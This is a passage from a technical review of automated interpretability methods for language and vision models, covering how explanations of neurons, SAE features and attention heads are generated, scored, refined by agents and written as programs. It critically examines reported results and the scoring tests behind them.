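2. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 candidates for each of 2,000 randomly chosen neurons. To make the candidates more varied, each prompt contained a different selection of 10 to 20 strongly activating contexts and one worked example drawn from a pool.
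3. A scorer ranked the candidates by simulation, on the 20 strongest contexts from the selection part of the text and five random ones.
4. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini on the winning descriptions.
5. The trained model wrote 25 new candidates for every neuron, and the highest-scoring one went into a public database.
6. The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on descriptions of 8,000 neurons from the database.

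Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. The small Llama explainer scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o mini, but the database contains descriptions from GPT-4o mini, which was faster to run with the resources available.

The scorer was also a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. It took a description and a passage as input and gave each token a number from 0 to 10, without the long prompt that an untrained scorer needs. Choi and colleagues trained a first scorer on randomly chosen candidates, used it to pick better candidates, and trained a second scorer on those.

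Choi and colleagues found that adding more worked examples to the prompt lowered the winning candidate's score, as did asking the explainer to reason step by step. They suspect that both changes lowered the score by making the candidates more alike. That can't be the whole reason, because extra worked examples also lowered the score when the explainer wrote only one candidate.

As the number of candidates k grew, the winner's average score rose quickly at first and then more slowly, following a power law. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates predicted the results for up to 50. Distillation raised the curve. Matching the score reached with 50 candidates from the distilled GPT-4o mini would have taken about 150 candidates from GPT-4o mini without distillation.

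These scores were measured on the same contexts used to select the winners, so they would have risen somewhat even if the candidates were equally good. Choi and colleagues measured this effect for 100 neurons. With 25 candidates, the winners' scores on the selection contexts and on fresh ones differed by only 0.04 on average. This difference is much smaller than in the example with 20 contexts above, which suggests that most of the improvement was real.

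A bias of 0.04 could still distort a close comparison, so Choi and colleagues used the text reserved for testing to compare their automatic descriptions with a human expert's. The expert, one of the researchers, wrote about three descriptions for each of 100 neurons and could revise them after seeing their scores on the selection contexts. On the reserved text, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. With an untrained Llama 70B as the scorer, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34. The result shows that the whole procedure can outperform a person working for a few minutes per neuron. It doesn't show that one automatic description is usually better than one human description, because the expert had far fewer attempts than the explainer.

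Writing the descriptions cost about $16,000 and scoring them about $5,200, for a total of $0.046 per neuron. Selection took 2,891 GPU hours because it scored 25 candidates per neuron. The researchers didn't score all the selected descriptions on fresh contexts because that would have taken another 116 GPU hours. At the same hourly price, these unbiased scores for the whole database would have added only about $200.

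The fresh contexts had the same limitation as the selection contexts, because most of them were strong activations and only a few were random. In early use, the researchers found neurons labelled as biblical that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and concluded that scoring should also include related text where the neuron is inactive. Puri and colleagues found lower purity among the explanations with the highest simulation scores, which suggests the same weakness.

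### Training on failures as well as winners

Choi and colleagues trained their explainers only on winning descriptions. *SAEExplainer* also uses candidates that sound plausible but fail. Its explainer works from an SAE feature's direction instead of activating contexts, but the training method doesn't depend on which input is used.

The explainer first learns to imitate existing labels from Neuronpedia. It then writes several candidates for each of a new set of features. Another language model writes texts from each candidate, and the subject model reads them. The score of candidate e is the highest activation that any of its texts produces:

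s(e) = max aₜ

where aₜ is the feature's activation on text t. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred explanation, w. The rejected explanation, l, is normally the best of the candidates that score clearly below it, so the difference between the two is often subtle.

The explainer then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β [log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l)])

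Here π is the probability the explainer gives an explanation, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this round of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the explainer may move from its starting point. The loss falls when w becomes more likely relative to l. After one round, the improved explainer writes new candidates, which supply pairs for the next.

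For a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the explainer's description before preference training was "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After the first round of training, the description mentioned shipbuilding and the fates of ships, and 80% of the texts activated the feature. The final description specified the building, commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and all of the texts activated the feature.

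The final tests used features absent from training. Averaged over two layers in each of three subject models, about 49% of the texts written from the trained explainer's descriptions activated the feature. The figure was 27% for Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini had written in one attempt, 41% for labels by GPT-5 and 43% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger explainers without special training therefore achieved most of the gain over the default labels. Earlier comparisons of explainers found smaller benefits, but they used detection, which barely penalises descriptions that are slightly too broad.

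The main test used new features, but it was similar to the training score. Both reward explanations that lead to activating text, so neither penalises narrow ones. The training score needs only one successful text per candidate, so it may also favour explanations that list many specific words. One successful explanation named the Dart programming language, two of its code libraries and several technical terms, and the test text written from it contained nearly all of them. The method also needs more computation than one-shot explanation because training runs the subject model on several texts for every candidate.

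### Revising against counterexamples

Best-of-k selection can only choose among explanations the explainer has already written, while revision changes an explanation in light of new evidence. Bills and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose possible counterexamples to its explanation, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation to fit the results.

Suppose GPT-4 starts with "the word stop" for the component in the running example. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

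| Text written to test the explanation | Activation on "stop" |
|---|---|
| You must stop at red lights | 0 |
| The train will stop in Leeds | 0 |
| They told him not to stop | 6 |

These three sentences rule out that explanation. They require only one or two more calls to GPT-4 per round and a very short text for the subject model to process.

Counterexamples of this kind are better at correcting explanations that are too broad than at finding missing meanings. GPT-4 can easily write varied sentences that contain "stop", but if the component also responds to the names of railway stations, GPT-4 would have to write about stations without any hint that they matter. Searching the corpus for strong activations that the explanation doesn't cover would be more likely to find a missing meaning like this.

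Bills and colleagues reported that revision raised scores, but whether a particular revision raises the score depends on the scoring contexts. Without hard negatives, such as uses of "stop" that don't follow a negation, changing "the word stop" to "stop after a negation" may not raise the score. The scoring contexts remain held out during revision as long as the counterexamples are new text and nobody uses the scores to decide which revision to keep.

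Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, changed both the explanations and the test to correct explanations that are too broad or that leave out a feature's other meanings. For hard negatives, they chose inactive sentences similar to the activating ones, instead of using features with similar directions. This test revealed biases in existing explanation methods that easier negatives had hidden.

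Ma and colleagues used a structured format that divides each explanation into parts. For the "stop" component, one part could describe "stop" after a negation and another could describe station names, so that a revision can correct one without changing the other. A tree-based explainer then refines the explanation over several rounds. It can try several revisions of the same explanation, so a bad revision doesn't end the search. Both changes improved the explanations, though each additional branch requires more writing and testing. Close negatives that guided a revision can't test it independently, so a fair score needs different ones.

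### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent is a language model that can use tools and choose its next step based on the results. For this task, it writes an input, reads the component's activation, and decides whether to revise its explanation or try another input.

MAIA, an agent from 2024, did this for components of vision models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, GPT-4V received a set of tools and a question about a neuron. It could retrieve the images that activated the neuron most, create new images from a description, edit existing ones, and keep a log of its experiments. Editing is especially useful because it changes one thing at a time. For the neuron that responds to grass near animals, an agent could remove the animal from a photograph and check whether the activation disappears.

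The researchers compared MAIA with the one-step method of Hernandez and colleagues and with human experimenters who had the same tools as MAIA. For each explanation, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. The prompts for all three explanations formed a common pool of 42. Using each explanation in turn, another copy of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. A good explanation should produce a large difference in activation between the two groups. The images were new, and the common pool made the test harder for narrow explanations, since a prompt written for a rival explanation could be picked as "least likely" and still activate the neuron.

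In a separate experiment, the researchers built artificial neurons whose correct descriptions they knew. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to the one-step method's and slightly preferred them to the human experimenters'.

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 to explain SAE features in language models. GPT-5 reads the ten contexts with the strongest activations and writes four competing hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it writes a test sentence and receives the feature's activation on that sentence. It can then accept the hypothesis, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try a different sentence. Once every hypothesis has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out, GPT-5 reviews the evidence and combines the accepted hypotheses, even unrelated ones, into one explanation.

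One feature in their study closely resembles the running example. Its one-shot explanation was English negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". Another feature had a one-shot explanation about locks and synchronisation in computer code. The agent confirmed this in several programming languages and found that "He turned the lock on the door" did not activate the feature.

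Han and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with one-shot explanations that GPT-5 wrote from the same contexts. In the generation test, a new sentence succeeded if its activation was more than half the highest activation among the original ten contexts. The prediction test was a simulation on held-out contexts with high, medium and low activations. The table shows their results averaged over four layers per model, with ten features in each layer.

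| Subject model | Generation, one-shot | Generation, agent | Prediction, one-shot | Prediction, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Both tests used text that was not used in the search, but the generation test closely resembles the agent's own experiments, in which it writes text and checks whether the feature responds. The much smaller gain in prediction is better evidence of how far the explanations improved, because the simulation score also falls when an explanation misses activations.

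Some of the agent's explanations look more like lists of test results than descriptions of general patterns. One describes a feature as responding to parts of "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster". This may accurately describe an odd feature, or the agent may only have recorded the results for the words it tried.

Each turn took between about 26,500 and 31,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the OpenAI-style prompt that Lee and colleagues measured. A researcher could use that many tokens to generate many one-shot explanations and keep the best, which would be a fairer comparison than a single attempt. Increasing the number of starting hypotheses from 5 to 15 raised predictive accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667.

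*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a similar agent called InterpAgent. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then calculates seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. It revises the hypothesis to improve the weakest measures, for up to four rounds, and selects the explanation with the best average rank across all seven. If several explanations with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports that the feature is polysemantic.

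A refined explanation ranked above the one-shot explanation for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each one-shot explanation was compared with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good and their errors were independent, a refined explanation would rank above the one-shot explanation 80% of the time. If the refined explanations shared all their errors, they would act as one, and the figure would be 50%. The first two results fall within this range, and Claude's exceeds it by only two of the 60 features tested, so all three are compatible with no improvement.

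The comparison is also weak because the measures used to choose the winner had already guided the revisions, so they were not a fresh test. The detection score also used only five activating and five non-activating texts, so chance could have strongly affected it. Individual cases still show that refinement can help. One feature's original label was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, while the refined labels identified informal French, which the original had missed. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the repeated model calls add to the cost but consider it affordable.

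Testing explanations against known answers avoids judging them by the same measures that guided the search. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built such a test from 84 small transformers trained to follow short programs, such as counting or sorting. Each model's program determines what its components do. The researchers gave each of 163 attention heads and feed-forward layers one of five general roles and a short description.

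The HyVE agent examines a component's activity, forms a hypothesis about its role, and writes code to test it. The agent can also test how the component affects the output by disabling it or replacing its activations with those from another input. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, the agent tries again with the rejected hypothesis in its prompt.

HyVE chose the correct role for 67% to 79% of the components, depending on the language model behind the agent. Always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. Its written descriptions did less well, averaging between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an agent could often identify a component's general type without correctly describing its specific function. Khan and colleagues did not compare the agent with a one-shot explainer, so the results don't show how much the experiments contributed to its accuracy.

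Most failures happened while the agent was testing its hypotheses. With the stronger language models, the initial hypotheses usually fitted the observations, but the agent then designed incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or ended without a clear answer. GPT-5.4 produced the soundest test plans, yet only 52% of its code ran without errors, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

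## Explanations written as programs

A sentence in English does not settle which text it covers, so the methods described so far need a language model to apply it. An executable description is code that takes text as input and computes a prediction of the component's behaviour. For the component that is active on "stop" after a negation, it could look like this:

```
NEGATIONS = {"don't", "won't", "can't", "not", "never"}

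def active(words, i):
    return i > 0 and words[i] == "stop" and words[i - 1] in NEGATIONS
```

(This version works on whole words to keep it short. A real one would work on the subject model's tokens.)

The code has only one meaning, so nobody has to decide what "related to" includes, and it gives the same answer every time. It also needs no scorer model, so a low score can't come from a scorer that misread the explanation. Running it takes almost no compute, so a researcher can test it on millions of tokens instead of a few dozen contexts. In that much text, sentences like "The bus will stop here" turn up without a special search. Because the code outputs a number, a researcher can also substitute that number for the real activation inside the subject model.

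But the program reduces "a negation" to a list of five words. It misses "couldn't stop" and "They never did stop", and it wrongly predicts activity in "Why not stop here?" if the component is inactive there. A longer list would fix some of these errors, but no list would be long enough for a component that responds to complaints or irony.

### Semantic regexes

The semantic regexes of Boggust and colleagues are a compromise between code and prose. They resemble regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text, but some of their elements refer to meaning. The researchers looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added an element to the language whenever a recurring pattern called for it. There are three basic elements, called primitives:

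| Primitive | Matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | an exact string | `[:symbol stop:]` matches "stop" |
| Lexeme | a word in any grammatical form | `[:lexeme stop:]` also matches "stops" and "stopped" |
| Field | anything in a category of meaning | `[:field negation:]` matches "don't" and "never" |

Modifiers combine the elements of a pattern. Two elements written in a row match only if the second immediately follows the first in the text, a vertical bar means "or", and a question mark makes an element optional. The context modifier restricts a pattern to text about a given subject. For example, `@{:context politics:}([:lexeme run:])` matches "she ran for office" but not "I run marathons".

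The three candidate explanations of the "stop" component are easy to write in this language:

| Explanation | Semantic regex |
|---|---|
| "the word stop" | `[:symbol stop:]` |
| "stop after don't" | `[:symbol don't stop:]` |
| "stop after a negation" | `[:field negation:][:symbol stop:]` |

The last one does not match "They never did stop", because "did" comes between the negation and "stop". Adding an optional element, `[:lexeme do:]?`, before "stop" would make it match. A looser version, `@{:context negation:}([:symbol stop:])`, could also match "Don't miss your stop". The English phrase "stop after a negation" could mean any of these, so an explainer writing a regex has to choose one.

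Boggust and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a short definition of the language, four worked examples and a feature's ten strongest contexts. They compared the resulting regexes with prose from the two Neuronpedia prompts. These are the average scores for GPT-2 features:

| | Clarity | Detection | Fuzzing | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, delimited format | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
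| Prose, token list | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Semantic regex | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The researchers' conclusion that regexes are on a par with prose holds for clarity, which measures whether text written from an explanation activates the feature. On the tests that use existing text, the regexes score below the better of the two prose formats, and their purity is below that of both formats in all three SAEs. The purity gap is largest for the smaller Gemma SAE, at 0.58 against 0.77. Part of the gap may come from the judge, GPT-4o mini, which was given only a brief definition of the language and sometimes misread the primitives. But the gap remained in a smaller test with GPT-4o as the judge.

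The regexes are shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 139 and 55 for the two prose formats. They are also more consistent. Given different samples of a feature's contexts, the explainer wrote an identical regex 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for prose from the token list and 0% for the delimited format. This consistency makes it easier to notice that two features do the same thing.

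Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI specialists to write phrases that should activate a feature and one near miss that should not. For 9 of 12 features, activations separated the phrases from the near miss at least as well when participants had read a regex as when they had read prose. One participant read a prose description of times in the "p.m." format, took it to mean any time in the evening, and left out the "p.m." that activates the feature. Nobody who read the regex `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` made that mistake. For a feature that responds to days of the week within full sentences, the brevity of the regex `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly.

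A language model still has to judge what a semantic regex matches, so semantic regexes are not fully executable. For example, a program cannot look up whether "hardly" belongs to `[:field negation:]`. Even a symbol can be ambiguous, since the semantic regex language does not specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` includes the capitalized "Fruit". Testing these explanations therefore still takes compute to run a scorer model, and the scorer can still make errors.

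### Token patterns and logical formulas

Older methods avoided the scorer by using only patterns that a program can check. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) builds token patterns for neurons automatically. It takes a passage that strongly activates a neuron and deletes everything except the token with the highest activation. It then restores the preceding tokens one at a time until the neuron regains at least half of its original activation. Next, it masks each remaining token in turn to find which ones matter. Tokens that don't matter become wildcards, and BERT suggests substitutes for the rest. From "Please don't stop now", the program would keep "don't stop", and BERT might suggest "won't" in place of "don't".

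Foote and colleagues tested the patterns on 50 neurons from each layer of a six-layer model. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages that activated it most strongly, built the patterns from half of them and tested the patterns on the other half. In the first layer, precision was 0.74 and recall was 0.85. By the last layer, they fell to 0.45 and 0.67, because later neurons respond to more abstract subjects, such as software licensing, that can be worded in many ways. The test used only passages that strongly activate the neuron, so it could not measure false alarms in other text.

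Gao and colleagues used an improved version of this method on SAE features for GPT-2, because scoring precision with GPT-4 took an extremely large amount of compute. They also tried the test that OpenAI had found too computationally demanding for routine use in 2023. They replaced each feature's activation with the value computed from its token patterns, rebuilt the layer's activations from these values, and measured how well GPT-2 still predicted the next token. GPT-2 predicted better than it would have if the patterns had captured only pairs of adjacent tokens. This test penalises false alarms as well as missed activations, and it gives more weight to errors that affect the output more. Gao and colleagues still considered the patterns too simple and hoped for a more expressive method that would need as little compute.

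Logical formulas can express more than token patterns if the concepts they combine are already available as labels. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, explained neurons in an image classifier with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They used a collection of images in which people had labelled every pixel with concepts, 1,105 in all. A neuron counted as active on the top 0.5% of its activations. The score of a formula was its intersection over union (IoU):

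IoU = pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true / pixels where at least one of these holds

The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It extends each with another concept, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length. The average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. For example, the best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17.

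Even the longer formulas overlap little with the neurons' activity. They can also be precise but unclear. One neuron appeared to detect vertical rails, but the image collection had no label for them, so its formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". This kind of search, called beam search, can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a way to break the IoU into parts so that a search is guaranteed to find the best formula.

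### From attention patterns to Python

A language model can explain components by writing code, without a fixed list of concepts. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used this approach for attention heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. For a text of n tokens, a head produces an n × n grid of weights A, where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j and each row sums to 1. Each explanation is a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a predicted grid, Â.

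The procedure has six steps:

1. The subject model reads texts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, while a program records each head's grids.
2. For each head, the program keeps the top 2.5% of the weights and lists them as pairs of tokens, grouped by size. In the published example from GPT-2, the list begins with pairs such as "everywhere" → "everywhere" (1.000), since nearly every token in that head attends to itself. The full prompt has about 4,000 tokens.
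3. The explainer, Claude Sonnet 4, writes candidate functions. They can use standard software for grammatical analysis, so a function could, for example, make each adjective attend to its noun.
4. The program runs each candidate and computes its IoU with the real grids. Code that fails to run gets a score of zero.
5. The explainer sees the real and predicted patterns for the sentences where the top candidate did best and worst, and it writes one revision.
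6. The program compares the original and the revision on held-out sentences and keeps the better one.

For grids of weights, the IoU becomes

IoU = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

with both sums over all pairs of tokens. The researchers produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150, or nine cents per head. They then pooled the programs into a library and looked for the best match for each head, whichever head the program was originally for.

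| Subject model | Heads | Best program, main text | Best program, appendix | Head's own program, appendix | Heads with a better program than their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 704 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 99.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 0.79 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

(The middle columns are mean IoUs. The fourth model, BERT, which reads in both directions, fitted its programs much less well.)

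Hayes and colleagues give different means for the same quantity in the main text and the appendix, and they do not explain why. The highest median they report for any model is 0.70. With a median no higher than that, Llama could have a mean of 0.79 only if the upper half of its heads averaged at least 0.88. But in the appendix they describe Llama's scores as generally moderate compared with GPT-2's. The claim that larger models are easier to fit is therefore doubtful.

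The last column matters more for the method. The program written from a head's own attention patterns was the best in the library for only six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama. The average gain of 0.39 in TinyLlama is too large to come only from picking the highest of many scores, though that does inflate the result somewhat. More likely, a few general programs fit many heads. For a substantial share of the heads in GPT-2, the best program attends mainly to the first token. Such a program may predict most of a head's attention weights, but it doesn't describe what distinguishes that head from the others.

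### What an IoU of 0.8 means

Because the rows of both grids sum to 1, the IoU depends on a single quantity. For any two numbers, the smaller plus the larger equals their sum:

min(a, b) + max(a, b) = a + b

Adding this up over all pairs of tokens gives 2n on the right, since each grid has n rows that sum to 1. Let m be the mean overlap, meaning the sum of the smaller weights in a row, averaged over the n rows. The smaller weights then total mn, the larger ones total 2n − mn, and

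IoU = mn / (2n − mn) = m / (2 − m)

A program with an IoU of 0.69 thus places about 82% of the attention correctly. The average IoU between GPT-2 heads and their own programs is 0.46, which corresponds to 63%.

Now consider a program that ignores the text and always gives the first token a weight of 1. Its overlap with each row is simply the weight that the real head gives to the first token:

| Head's average weight on the first token | IoU of the first-token program |
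|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 |

For a head that puts 90% of its weight on the first token, this program scores 0.82, which is higher than any model's mean score. The score is the same however the head distributes the other 10%.

Heads like this are common. The attention weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere, and during training many heads learn to put it on the first token. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with random and uniform patterns, but not with a program that always attends to the first token, so their scores don't show how much the programs capture beyond attention to that token.

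### Which contexts should count most

The weight on a sink usually has little effect. At each token, a head's output is a weighted sum

oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where the value vector vⱼ holds the information that the head takes from token j. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value vector as approximately zero, following earlier measurements. The weight on that token then adds almost nothing to the output, and the remaining weight acts as a volume control for everything else. The IoU nevertheless counts a weight of 0.9 on the sink nine times as much as a weight of 0.1 that may produce the whole output.

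A head can also be idle for most tokens and important for a few. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows this with a single head trained to output nothing for flagged tokens and reproduce the others. The head learned to send the flagged tokens' attention to a token whose value vector was close to zero.

Suppose another invented head carries information about negation to the word "stop". Its input is "Well, she said they did not stop the bus", which has ten tokens including the comma. At "stop", the head puts a weight of 0.8 on "not" and 0.2 on "Well". At every other token, it puts all its weight on "Well". The value vectors of "Well" and the comma are zero, and the value vector of "not" has length 10. The head's output therefore has length 8 at "stop" and is zero everywhere else.

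Three programs try to describe it:

- P: every token attends to the first token.
- Q: "stop" attends to the negation before it, and other tokens attend to the latest comma, or to themselves if there is none yet.
- R: every token after a negation attends to the negation, and other tokens attend to the first token.

To make the important tokens count more, a researcher can multiply each row by a weight wᵢ, here the length of the head's real output at that token:

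weighted IoU = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

The last column of the table instead gives the sum of the lengths of the differences between the head's real output and the output it would have with the program's weights.

| Program | IoU | Weighted IoU | Total error in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.85 | 0.11 | 8 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.67 | 2 |
| R | 0.64 | 0.67 | 22 |

Weighting reverses the order of P and Q. P has by far the best IoU but misses the head's only effect on the output. Q is right about "stop", and its mistake about where the head attends at rest doesn't affect the output.

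The weighted score also has a flaw, because it doesn't distinguish Q from R. R makes the head write information about negation at "the" and "bus", where the real head writes nothing. Those rows have a weight of zero, so the false positives don't lower R's score. A score weighted toward the contexts where a component matters favours broad explanations, as does a test that uses only activating contexts. Comparing the outputs avoids this by counting every token where either the head or the program has an effect.

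The methods in this section differ in which weights or activations they select to explain. Hayes and colleagues show the explainer the largest attention weights. In the example, nine weights of 1.0 go to "Well", so selecting by size could easily leave out the 0.8 that goes to "not". Mu and Andreas's formulas describe only the largest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extends their method by computing a separate IoU for each range of activations, so that weaker activations get formulas too.

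The size of the effect is a better guide for attention heads. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models, and set the output of the heads they found to zero. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, within 1% of the original. The length of a head's output relative to others in its layer was among the three best measures in 13 of the 14 models. Relying on the attention weight on the first token missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, partly because a head can also be inactive when it attends to several tokens with small value vectors. Causal importance is more relevant still, because it also takes later layers into account.

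Choosing by effect involves a trade-off in real models too. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes SAE features trained on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads, using rules derived from the model's weights instead of written by an explainer. One simple rule is that a feature is active on "then" if "If" appears earlier in the text. Most features need many such rules, so the researchers compared ranking them by the size of the model's weights with ranking them by their estimated effect on the feature's activation on a small set of texts. Ranking by effect found more of the activations with fewer rules, but it had lower precision.

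Some rules describe what prevents activation. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, but less active if the text contains "twitter", because that word draws attention away from the rest of the address. As with feature absorption, activating contexts are unlikely to reveal this exception. Reading rules from the weights also has limits, because the rules fit worse in higher layers.

### Replacing real heads with programs

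Hayes and colleagues also put their programs into the subject models, replacing a head's attention weights with the program's grid while the model reads a text. The network still computes the value vectors, so the program determines which tokens the head draws from but not what information it takes from them.

The researchers replaced the heads with the highest IoU first and measured perplexity, which is how badly the model predicts the next token, on TinyStories. They report that replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs from a different category than the head's own raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. This comparison is weak because a wrong program can make an idle head write misleading information into the model.

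Setting the same heads to zero is a fairer comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs did better than zeroing at every level of replacement tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced, and then the programs did better. Hayes and colleagues infer that the first heads replaced are mostly attention sinks and contribute little.

In the IoU formula for a first-token program, m is the head's average weight on the first token, so ranking heads by IoU is the same as ranking them by that weight. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed single heads from Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Removing heads with a high average weight on the first token consistently had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, while removing some of the others lowered it. A ranking that starts with the best-fitting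 programs therefore tends to start with heads whose removal has little effect on the model.

On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing 30% to 40% of the heads with programs did not significantly reduce accuracy. Hayes and colleagues take this to mean that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But zeroing the heads preserved accuracy about as well as the programs did, until roughly half of the heads were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. The benchmarks can't support the claim for these two models, since removing that many heads hardly changes accuracy.

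They are also not very sensitive. Each result rests on 200 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

and a loss of a few percentage points could go unnoticed. Sok and colleagues saw how far the two measures can diverge when they removed a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B's components, starting with those that put the most weight on the first token. Average accuracy fell only from 0.673 to 0.631, but perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. The perplexity results are therefore the better evidence that the programs preserve something, at least on the simple stories that they were written from.

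Even a clear advantage over zeroing would not show that a program's rules matter. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, replaced each head's attention with its average pattern over many texts, which stays the same whatever the model reads. They did this in BERT and two related models, with a small classifier trained on top for each task. Half of the heads could usually go without a major loss, and replacing all of them reduced performance by 8% on average. The table shows three of the tasks for RoBERTa, one of the models, with every head replaced:

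| Task | Original attention | Average pattern | All heads set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

A fixed pattern therefore recovers much of what zeroing destroys, without any rule about the text. These models read in both directions, and the trained classifiers may have compensated for some of the damage, so the results may not hold for Llama. But a program that beats zeroing may do no better than a fixed pattern. Hayes and colleagues did not test average patterns, or a first-token program for every head, replacing heads in the same order. Either comparison would show how much the text-dependent parts of their programs contribute.

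For very small models, researchers can translate the whole network into a program instead of fitting programs to its behaviour. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does this with a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Under a simplifying assumption about how the model rescales its activations, the translation reproduces the model's output exactly. But the direct translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it must be simplified before people can read it. For small models trained on algorithmic tasks, this often produces a short, readable program.

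## Whether the score measures the explanation

A program that always attends to the first token can match many attention heads without describing what distinguishes them. Explanations in words have a similar problem, because a scorer may get part of its score without the explanation. To find out how large that part could be, Chen wrote explanation-free rules, which are simple programs that take the same test as the scorer but have no access to the explanation or the words of the text. They use only side effects of how the test was built, such as the number of marked tokens. If such a rule scores as high as a language model given the explanation, the model's score alone is weak evidence that the explanation is right.

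### Cues in public tests

Neuronpedia publishes the results of fuzzing runs, with the scorer's answer for each context. Chen took 1,001 of these runs, covering 500 randomly chosen features of an SAE for GPT-2 small. Each run has about 20 activating contexts and five non-activating ones. The scorer judges whether the marked tokens in each context fit the explanation. The stored data leave out the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the public scoring code. The code also reproduced the stored order of the contexts in every run, which supports the reconstruction.

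The code marks tokens differently in the two kinds of context. In an activating context, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that context. A non-activating context has no such tokens, so the code marks arbitrary ones, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating contexts, rounded up. That average includes tokens too weakly active to be marked, so non-activating contexts get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating contexts.

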